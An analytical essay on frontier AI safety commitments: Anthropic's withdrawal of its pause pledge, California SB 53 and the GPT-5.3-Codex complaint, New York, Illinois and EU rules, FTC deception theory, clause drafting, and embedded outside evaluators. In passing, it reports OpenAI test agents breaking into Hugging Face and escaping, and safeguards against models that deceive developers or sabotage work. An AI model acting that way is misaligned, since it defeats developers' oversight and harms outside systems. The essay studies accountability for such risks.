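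In his view, the policy had a more mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to hire and spend more, but perhaps to focus too much on theft of model weights and too little on ordinary weaknesses. The higher levels did not motivate people in the same way, because the goals seemed out of reach. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

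Karnofsky therefore prefers the goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic intended to be ambitious but achievable. He compares them to a personal record, since an amateur runner will get faster by trying to beat their own record than by aiming for the world record. He admits that the embarrassment of missing a goal is a weaker incentive than having to stop training, but hopes that more realistic goals will make up for this.

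Mowshowitz replies that public anger over broken commitments was what enforced them. Karnofsky complains that people treat any loosening as dishonourable, and wants them to judge each change on its merits. That is reasonable, but it makes embarrassment a weaker penalty, because a company can nearly always find some merit in a change that suits it.

Karnofsky's argument that rigid promises can require harmful acts is harder to answer. Anthropic may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He thinks that if it paused during that period, it would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. Anthropic would lose much of its influence without making AI safer.

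Karnofsky says the old rule also distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If staff found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down, which would have hurt it badly. He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

This admission about self-judged clauses comes from someone who worked under one. Anthropic reduced the pressure by making the finding less consequential. It could also have given the decision to an outside body with less to lose. Karnofsky points out that reviewers with enough expertise and independence are hard to find. GovAI's analysts accept that this may be true, but think Anthropic could do more to help create suitable organisations, for instance by committing to work with them.

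Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause. He has a private document on the circumstances that might call for one, but has little confidence that he could turn it into a reliable rule. The document may help Anthropic make better decisions, but it gives no assurance to people outside the company, who cannot see it and wanted a promise because they were unsure whether to trust Anthropic's judgement.

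Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the old policy bound Anthropic to pause, alone if necessary, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, says in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the policy's early text and many employees' statements made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they now are. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism.

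### Why GovAI's analysts became more positive

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, giving only their own views in GovAI's analysis, write that they at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic dropping the pledge. They worried that without it Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They doubt that Anthropic would get the same reaction by describing the risk as unacceptable in a Risk Report and justifying the release anyway.

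Williams and Freund became more positive after reading the rest of the policy more closely. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. Its Risk Reports would cover some models that only its own staff could use, and would explain its decisions to proceed, which no other leading developer did in a structured way. The Roadmap set specific goals for the near future, whereas the old policy had referred to ASL-4 standards that nobody had properly defined. They also thought Anthropic had given up less than it seemed, because they had already doubted that it would pause.

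They describe three options that Anthropic had. It could keep the pledge and pause, which it believed would make it lose its influence. It could keep the pledge and later use the exit clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and offer more transparency. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

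This reasoning assumes that Anthropic would not have kept its word, which is also what the harshest critics believe. Dropping the pledge does not remove the temptation they describe, because Anthropic can still use a marginal risk argument in a Risk Report to justify going ahead, although with more explanation and oversight than before.

Williams and Freund remain concerned that other companies might copy the loosening without the transparency, and that Anthropic still grades its own work. They suggest that Anthropic could have made commitments that didn't depend on what rivals did, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They also think that if the real problem is collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic must push harder for regulation.

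Chris Painter of METR also worried that without a fixed threshold, which can force a company to stop and take notice, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

### Breach, amendment and disappointed expectations

To show that Anthropic breached the written pledge, a critic would have to identify a model that the company trained or deployed before 24 February 2026 without the safeguards Version 2.2 required. Withdrawing the pledge was not itself a breach.

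The most plausible candidate is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had placed below the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks before the change, despite growing doubt. If Anthropic was too unsure to show that the model was below the threshold, as required, it should have treated the model as having crossed it. But that would have required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already introduced, and a written case about the risks from misaligned goals. Its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 covers similar material. To establish that a pause was due, a critic would have to show that the security or the written case was inadequate. Mowshowitz and Habryka do not try to show this, because they object to the withdrawal of the pledge.

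Anthropic may have breached its amendment procedure by failing to record some of Version 3.0's 86 material changes, but the duty to record changes is separate from the pledge.

The evidence that Anthropic validly amended the policy is fairly good. Version 2.2 let the board change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Mowshowitz says he has confirmation that the board approved the changes, though only "very recently". According to Thomas, staff had been discussing something like the new approach since January 2025 and had been able to read similar drafts for at least three months, so this was not a sudden decision by one executive. There is no sign that a pause was due when the board acted, so the amendment probably did not cancel a duty that had already begun.

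Some doubts remain about the procedure. Anthropic had promised to publish changes before they took effect, but it announced Version 3.0 on the day it took effect. The announcement also does not describe the board's vote or the trustees' advice. A strict reader could call the amendment defective, but correcting the defects would only have delayed it. If the amendment was valid, Anthropic had the power to withdraw the pledge, but doing so could still have been unfair to people.

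The strongest criticism is that Anthropic disappointed reasonable expectations, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. It repeated the pledge in May 2025, three months after Karnofsky had started pushing for a replacement. Anthropic writes in Version 3.0 that the old policy had committed it to acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that readers should have understood the pledge as conditional on competitors.

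Employees' statements also support this, though they dispute some of the details. When someone complained that the first version of the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and accused critics of not having read it. He now says he meant that the policy stated clear conditions, not that they would never change. Thomas thinks this exchange is a poor example, but expects that colleagues did sometimes use the policy to dismiss critics.

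The policy did state that Anthropic could revise it, so nobody could reasonably expect the text to stay the same. Habryka accepts that employees told him this, but he says they spoke of revising the policy as they learned what worked, which is very different from making the central pledge depend on rivals. A reasonable reader in 2025 could have expected Anthropic to change its tests and safeguards, and to loosen them if a reckless competitor got ahead, but otherwise to keep the pledge, and Anthropic did not meet that expectation.

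It is less clear how much anyone lost by believing the pledge. Critics say people chose jobs because of it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that Anthropic used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas agrees it played some part in recruitment but questions whether it made regulation worse. Karnofsky is surprised by how few specific examples he has seen of who promised what and who made plans because of it. Recruiting emails or messages to investors could help settle the question.

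Karnofsky's defence weakens Anthropic's new promises. If people should have known that Anthropic might withdraw the old pledge, they now have even more reason to expect that it might withdraw the commitments in Version 3.0, including the promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead.

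## Laws that hold a company to its own framework

A developer that ignores its own safety framework usually breaks no contract, because nobody gave it anything in return for its promises. But since January 2026, it may be breaking California law. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025).

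### What California requires

SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model must have a framework only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the act's penalties apply only to those above the revenue threshold.

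The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

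A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The words "comply with" make the company's own commitments legal duties. If a developer commits in its framework to secure its model weights against criminal gangs by 1 March and misses the date, it has violated the act, even if its engineers did their best.

If the developer announces on 2 March that its weights are secure, it may commit a second violation, because the act also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If the developer's testers had carefully checked the system and wrongly passed it, the exemption might well cover the announcement. It would not cover the missed deadline, because it applies only to statements.

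The ban matters more because developers can't stay silent. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework. Every release therefore produces a public account of compliance that officials can compare with what happened.

The penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company required to publish a framework, and far less for the leading developers. The act doesn't define how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a developer that runs an insecure system for a month commits one violation or thirty. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the act doesn't authorize orders to pause training or withdraw a model.

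The act may do more to expose failures than to punish them. A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. If staff responsible for managing the most serious risks have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the act, it cannot retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General. Their evidence could decide a dispute over a self-judged clause.

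### What the law leaves to the developer

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but leaves the content to the developer. For example, the developer must describe how it approaches dangerous capabilities, but it chooses the thresholds. It must also describe how it approaches the use of outside assessors, though the act doesn't require it to hire any.

If a developer promises in its framework that "we will not release a model until we judge it safe", it complies by making that judgement. The Attorney General could win by showing that nobody made the judgement, or perhaps that it was dishonest, but not by showing that a better-informed company would have judged differently. Exit clauses and wording such as "may pause" also keep their effect, so a developer could rely on them in court.

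The act can therefore penalise the more careful of two companies. If one developer promises three outside tests before each release and carries out two, while its rival promises and carries out none, only the first has broken the law. Its lawyers may advise it to promise less next year. A legislature could avoid this by setting a minimum number of tests, but it would then have to decide which tests are worth running, and the best ones change every few months. California's legislators instead aimed mainly at transparency, and wrote that additional legislation may be needed for smaller developers.

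A developer can also still change its framework, even in ways that weaken it. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Silent changes are therefore riskier than they were when Zhu's study found so many of them, because a developer that fails to justify a material change now breaks the law. But the act doesn't require the justification to be a good one.

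The act also does not clearly require advance notice of changes. If the developer with the 1 March deadline decides on 20 February to move it to June, it has until 22 March to publish the change. The public might not learn about the new deadline until three weeks after the old one passed. The state could reply that the developer must comply with its *published* framework, so the old deadline binds until the new text appears. The act supports this reading by requiring courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes, but it does not settle the point.

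### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards its own framework required.

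GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Among other safeguards for models at that level, the framework requires protections "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. These protections are meant to stop a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work, and they apply when OpenAI's own staff use the model widely, whether or not customers can.

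In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the day the model was released, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only if a model combined High cybersecurity skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, and it told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

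The framework gives this reading some support. A column next to the list of safeguards describes the risks they address. There, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its restraints could undermine the company's oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. One can reasonably think that a safeguard applies only where its risk exists.

But the condition appears in the description of the risk and is missing from the requirement. A separate table in the framework also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in *any* tracked category of danger. If OpenAI's reading is right, the cybersecurity entry adds little to that general rule. This isn't conclusive, because companies do repeat themselves in policies.

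Before the dispute, an April 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, summarised the clause as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment at the High level, without mentioning autonomy. The summary included the word "probably", which suggests that the text was not perfectly clear even then. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said after the release that the clause didn't look ambiguous to him.

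The interpretation matters because OpenAI conceded much of the rest. It had monitored internal use of its coding models only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this did not prevent harm in the way its framework's formal safeguards report would require. If the clause applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it had complied.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to decide whether the model was autonomous enough. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitute tests and its experts' opinions. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule the ability out, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

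The system card contains evidence both for and against long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI wrote that its results suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult problems for tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in another set that required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. The framework also sets a demanding standard for long-range autonomy, which includes deceiving people where an attack requires it.

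OpenAI applied the cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High level, but it withheld the safeguards for autonomy because the model had not demonstrated that ability. If it had treated uncertainty about autonomy the same way as uncertainty about cybersecurity, it would probably have had to apply the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the clause.

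OpenAI's sincerity might protect its public statements about compliance under SB 53's good-faith exception, particularly as the company disclosed the problem with its wording. But if a court decided that the clause required the safeguards, an honest misreading would not be a defence to failing to comply, although it might reduce the penalty. A judge might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking an unclear sentence, but excusing it would reward unclear drafting, because a developer could choose the more convenient meaning whenever it released a model.

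The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and no official finding on the complaint is public. The clause came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards. That incident shows why the safeguards matter, but it involved other models and doesn't settle whether OpenAI had to apply them in February.

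### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), developers in all three states must publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further, barring large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have violated that outside standard while following its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended version as sharing California's core template. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. It will require faster reports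 of safety incidents, within 72 hours according to Hochul's office, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

Illinois added a yearly audit requirement when its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that, starting in 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

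In the complaint against OpenAI, an auditor with access to company records could have established which safeguards were in place when staff began using GPT-5.3-Codex, and whether OpenAI's experts had considered the model's autonomy before the release or only after someone noticed the problem. The auditor could also have asked OpenAI to settle what the clause meant months earlier, when no product launch depended on the answer.

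An audit checks whether a company met its duties, but the company writes the framework that contains most of them. An auditor can report that a developer never ran a promised test. If the developer promised only to use its judgement, the auditor can check that someone did so and left a record, but has no legal standard for deciding that the risk was too high. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient. Illinois's rules on access to information and on publishing the results, listed in the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, partly address this.

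These laws may not last in their current form. President Trump has signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### Europe's outside standard

The European Union gives companies a similar role in writing the standard, but a regulator can overrule them. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, whatever they have promised. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

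The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Under the code, each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable and justifies that limit in its framework. It defines levels of risk for its models, usually by what they can do, and must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It may develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory is still bound by its standard and must act, for instance by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model,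 and assess the risks again before going ahead.

Signatories must also report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the computing threshold. It must give the AI Office its unredacted framework and any updates within five business days of approving them. It must normally submit a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the market. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

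Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

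| Law | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | Outside check on each developer | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The developer | No annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Annual independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
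| EU AI Act, with the code | The developer, but the Commission can disagree | Evaluation by the AI Office or its experts | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The important difference is that even if a developer follows its framework exactly and honestly judges a model acceptable, the Commission could still conclude that the developer had not mitigated the risk as the AI Act requires. The Commission may be reluctant to overrule a company that knows far more about the model than it does. Its power to do so is also only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how the AI Office will use it.

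### Anthropic's two documents

A law that enforces a company's framework also has to specify which document is the framework. Anthropic has two that could qualify. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy that act and other regulations. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its promise to delay when it is in the lead, would remain its "voluntary safety policy".

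There are good reasons for this separation. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on its most central measures, and the details that regulations require would clutter it. A company may also be willing to promise more when breaking a promise risks embarrassment but not fines, so Anthropic might publish fewer ambitious goals if the law covered all of them.

Some of Anthropic's most important promises may have no legal force. Its account of its SB 53 compliance framework covers how it evaluates dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents, but not pausing or delaying a model. If the promise to delay appears only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic could break it and argue that it had still complied with the framework.

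California might not accept that argument. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit this definition whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic could reply that the act requires "a" framework, which it has provided, and that a company should not face penalties for publishing a second set of promises that no law required. Both readings seem possible, and no court has decided between them.

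Even if the duty to comply does not cover Anthropic's voluntary policy, and the policy is therefore unenforceable, a false statement about it could still be illegal. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. Anthropic would risk breaking the law if it claimed to have followed the policy when it knew it had not.

When Anthropic introduced the compliance framework, it wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". About two months later, it dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53 probably would not have prevented this even if the act had covered the policy, because Anthropic made the change openly and published an explanation. As the word "quietly" suggests, the act makes it harder for a company to abandon a commitment in secret but does little to stop it from doing so publicly.

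Several other kinds of promise are also difficult or impossible to enforce under SB 53. A court has almost nothing to enforce when a company says it will "strive" to meet a goal. Commitments about harms too small to count as catastrophic may not be part of the framework. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue can break its own framework without penalty under the act, even if its model is as capable as any other.

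### Broken promises as deception

Where these laws don't apply, consumer law might. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, even through promises the companies had no legal duty to make.

In September 2026, the leaders of six companies made one such promise when they signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* lists the companies as OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google, and reports that the document was called a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles". The companies promised "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reports that the accord also covers an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although NDTV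 Profit reports that Trump described it as "morally binding".

The accord lets the companies decide whether their controls are robust. It is much easier to check whether a company has an external auditor. If one of the six advertised that it had met the accord's terms but had never appointed an auditor, the accord would give no one a right to sue, but the FTC might treat the advertisement as deceptive.

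Under the policy statement it has used since 1983, the FTC would have to show that the company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. It would also have to show that the claim, omission or act was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

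A broken promise does not always meet the first requirement. If a developer sincerely promises in January to run outside tests before every release, then runs out of time in June and skips them, its January statement was not a lie. But if it leaves the promise on its website after it stops running the tests, the page misdescribes its current practice. A self-judged promise is harder to challenge, because it misleads only if the company doesn't actually make the judgement or has no reasonable basis for it.

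What a reasonable consumer would understand depends on the whole document. An amendment clause, or a statement that a goal is not a hard commitment, makes it harder to argue that anyone was misled. Such language would help the company less if it had made firmer claims in its advertising than in its policy.

Materiality may be the hardest requirement to meet. The FTC normally presumes that an express claim matters to consumers, and it treats safety claims as important. But its usual safety cases involve dangers to a product's buyers. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters may not choose it because of how the developer would respond to a model that could help build biological weapons. It would be easier to show that the commitment mattered to a hospital or bank that compared developers' safety policies before signing a contract.

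The FTC's privacy cases show how the law could hold an AI developer to its own framework. In one, Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, told customers it would not rent out their personal information without consent. It rented the information out anyway, and later changed its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that breaking the promise was deceptive, and that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. The company settled, so no court ruled on either claim.

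A developer that amends its framework only after breaking it is in a similar position to Gateway Learning. The comparison is weaker for customers who arrive later. Gateway's existing customers had relied on the old policy when they handed over information, whereas most readers of a safety framework have given the developer nothing.

Even in a successful case, the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act of this kind, but it can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct and seek penalties if the company disobeys. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated such an order on privacy. An order requiring a developer to keep its published safety promises would therefore be much stronger than the promises alone.

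The FTC has begun to investigate AI companies, though not necessarily for deception. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes an industry-wide FTC investigation of the dangers AI may pose to consumers, and quotes no theory of deception.

California went further on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, and missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping while assuring the public that the tests were under strict controls and constant oversight. OpenAI responded that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for something every major AI developer had encountered.

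Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither report mentions SB 53. The claim about misleading assurances resembles the argument the FTC could make, but the nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. The state can try to prove that OpenAI's testing endangered the public without establishing what the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI could not defeat that claim just by showing that it had followed its framework, because SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place.

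## Drafting a commitment that survives its own failure

A developer can close most of the ways out of a self-judged commitment by changing a few sentences, though each change costs it something. Take this invented clause:

> If we conclude that a model could help an untrained person build a biological weapon, we will not release it until we judge our safeguards adequate.

The ban on release already applies even if the developer fails its own standard. But the developer may never conclude that the model is dangerous, or may judge weak safeguards adequate. It can also rewrite the clause, or admit the failure and keep using the model internally.

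### Five changes to one clause

Internal use is the easiest gap to close. The developer can add a fallback duty: "Until then we will also use the model only for safety research, and we will publish a notice within 14 days of any failed assessment." It would then break its commitment if it found its safeguards inadequate and still let staff use the model for other work. The word "also" keeps the main duty in force, as in Chisholm's puzzle. If the commitment said "or" instead, the developer could publish a notice and release the model.

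Once a fallback duty applies, the company loses the use of its best model, possibly for months. The duty also gives staff another reason to avoid the finding that triggers it, which is the pressure Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic. If the company still decides for itself whether to make that finding, adding the duty could make the clause less effective.

The second change makes restraint the default when the evidence is unclear. The clause now begins "Unless we can show that the chance is below 2 percent that a model could help...". The developer can no longer release a model just because it is undecided about the risk, so poor tests no longer help it justify a release. "Cannot rule out" triggers already work this way, but usually without a number. Nobody can measure such a chance precisely, so deciding whether a model falls below 2 percent is partly a matter of opinion. The stated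 threshold still lets a critic ask why the developer accepted one model and held back another when the evidence was equally doubtful.

This change will hold back some harmless models. Suppose a developer trains ten models in a year, and its tests clear six, find one dangerous and are inconclusive for three. The original clause restrains only the dangerous model, while the new one also restrains the three with inconclusive results. If those three are harmless, customers wait for them without any gain in safety.

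Third, the developer has someone else make both findings, by replacing "we can show" and "we judge" with "an outside reviewer finds". A company whose honest judgment is biased in its own favor can then no longer clear its own model. But it has to reveal secrets to the reviewer and wait for an answer. The reviewer may also err towards caution, since people will blame it for approving a dangerous model but probably not for delaying a safe one.

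The reviewer also needs enough time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested GPT-6 Astra's biology skills before release. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but received only four. According to a voluntary standard adopted by several evaluation organisations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Under the redrafted clause, a rushed reviewer can decline to make the finding, and the model stays unreleased.

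The fourth change delays amendments: "A change that weakens this commitment, including this sentence, takes effect 90 days after we publish it." This stops the developer from loosening a rule a week before it applies, as Anthropic did with its security standard before releasing Claude Opus 4. Without the words "including this sentence", the developer could remove the delay first and then weaken the rest immediately. The developer may have to keep a bad rule for three months, but it can still tighten the commitment at once.

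A developer could get round the delay by waiting. Suppose the reviewer refuses to clear a model on 1 March. The developer could publish an amendment on 2 March, wait for it to take effect on 31 May, and release the same model on 1 June. The last change therefore stops amendments from excusing past failures. An amendment does not apply to models the developer has already trained, and it does not end duties that have already begun. This could leave an old model bound by a rule that everyone now agrees was mistaken, so the clause should let the reviewer lift the restriction.

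With all five changes, the commitment reads:

> We will not release a model until an outside reviewer finds either that the chance it could help an untrained person build a biological weapon is below 2 percent or that our safeguards are adequate. Until then, we will use the model only for safety research. We will publish a notice within 14 days of any failed assessment. A change that weakens this commitment, including a change to this sentence, takes effect 90 days after we publish it. Unless the reviewer agrees, the change does not apply to models we have already trained or excuse past failures.

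The developer can still break this promise, which may be unenforceable without a contract or a statute. But it would be much harder for the developer to release the model and claim to have kept its word, and its best remaining way to do so would be to choose a friendly reviewer.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that month that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry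 To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

So far, Anthropic has gone further. By 15 October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted material.

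These terms are much better than the ones evaluators usually get. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish.

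METR is mostly independent of AI companies. It takes no payment from them or their executives, but it gets free use of their products. It told NPR's readers in a published disclosure that this access gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations, where the people who understand the technology have often worked together.

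OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would admit staff from the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, in a pilot that will last six weeks according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

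Assessors can see unreleased models, source code and training data where their task requires it, but they have much less freedom to look around than an employee does. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that none of the four assessor groups can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage an employee who knows that a safety judgement was dishonest from contacting them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

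In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The programme is a pilot, so OpenAI may still do what Altman promised, but nobody should count the promise as kept yet.

Evaluators at both companies can embarrass management but cannot stop it. Anthropic's executives still decide whether to go ahead, and OpenAI's assessors produce reports. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves, and she wants rules that make companies fix the deficiencies testers find. The redrafted clause does this for one danger by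 keeping the model unreleased until the reviewer is satisfied.

### The trustees and the paid auditor

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could help with a different problem, which is who picks the reviewer. Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic has had to arrange an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report whenever the trustees ask, and the trustees must approve the reviewers. The reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The trustees receive the report, the internal criticism of it and regular briefings.

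The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they have less reason than its executives to prefer a lenient reviewer. But their power covers only Risk Reports, and Anthropic can release a model between reports. The review they request may be "public or private", and the policy doesn't specify who chooses. A private review might change the directors' minds, but outsiders would learn nothing from it.

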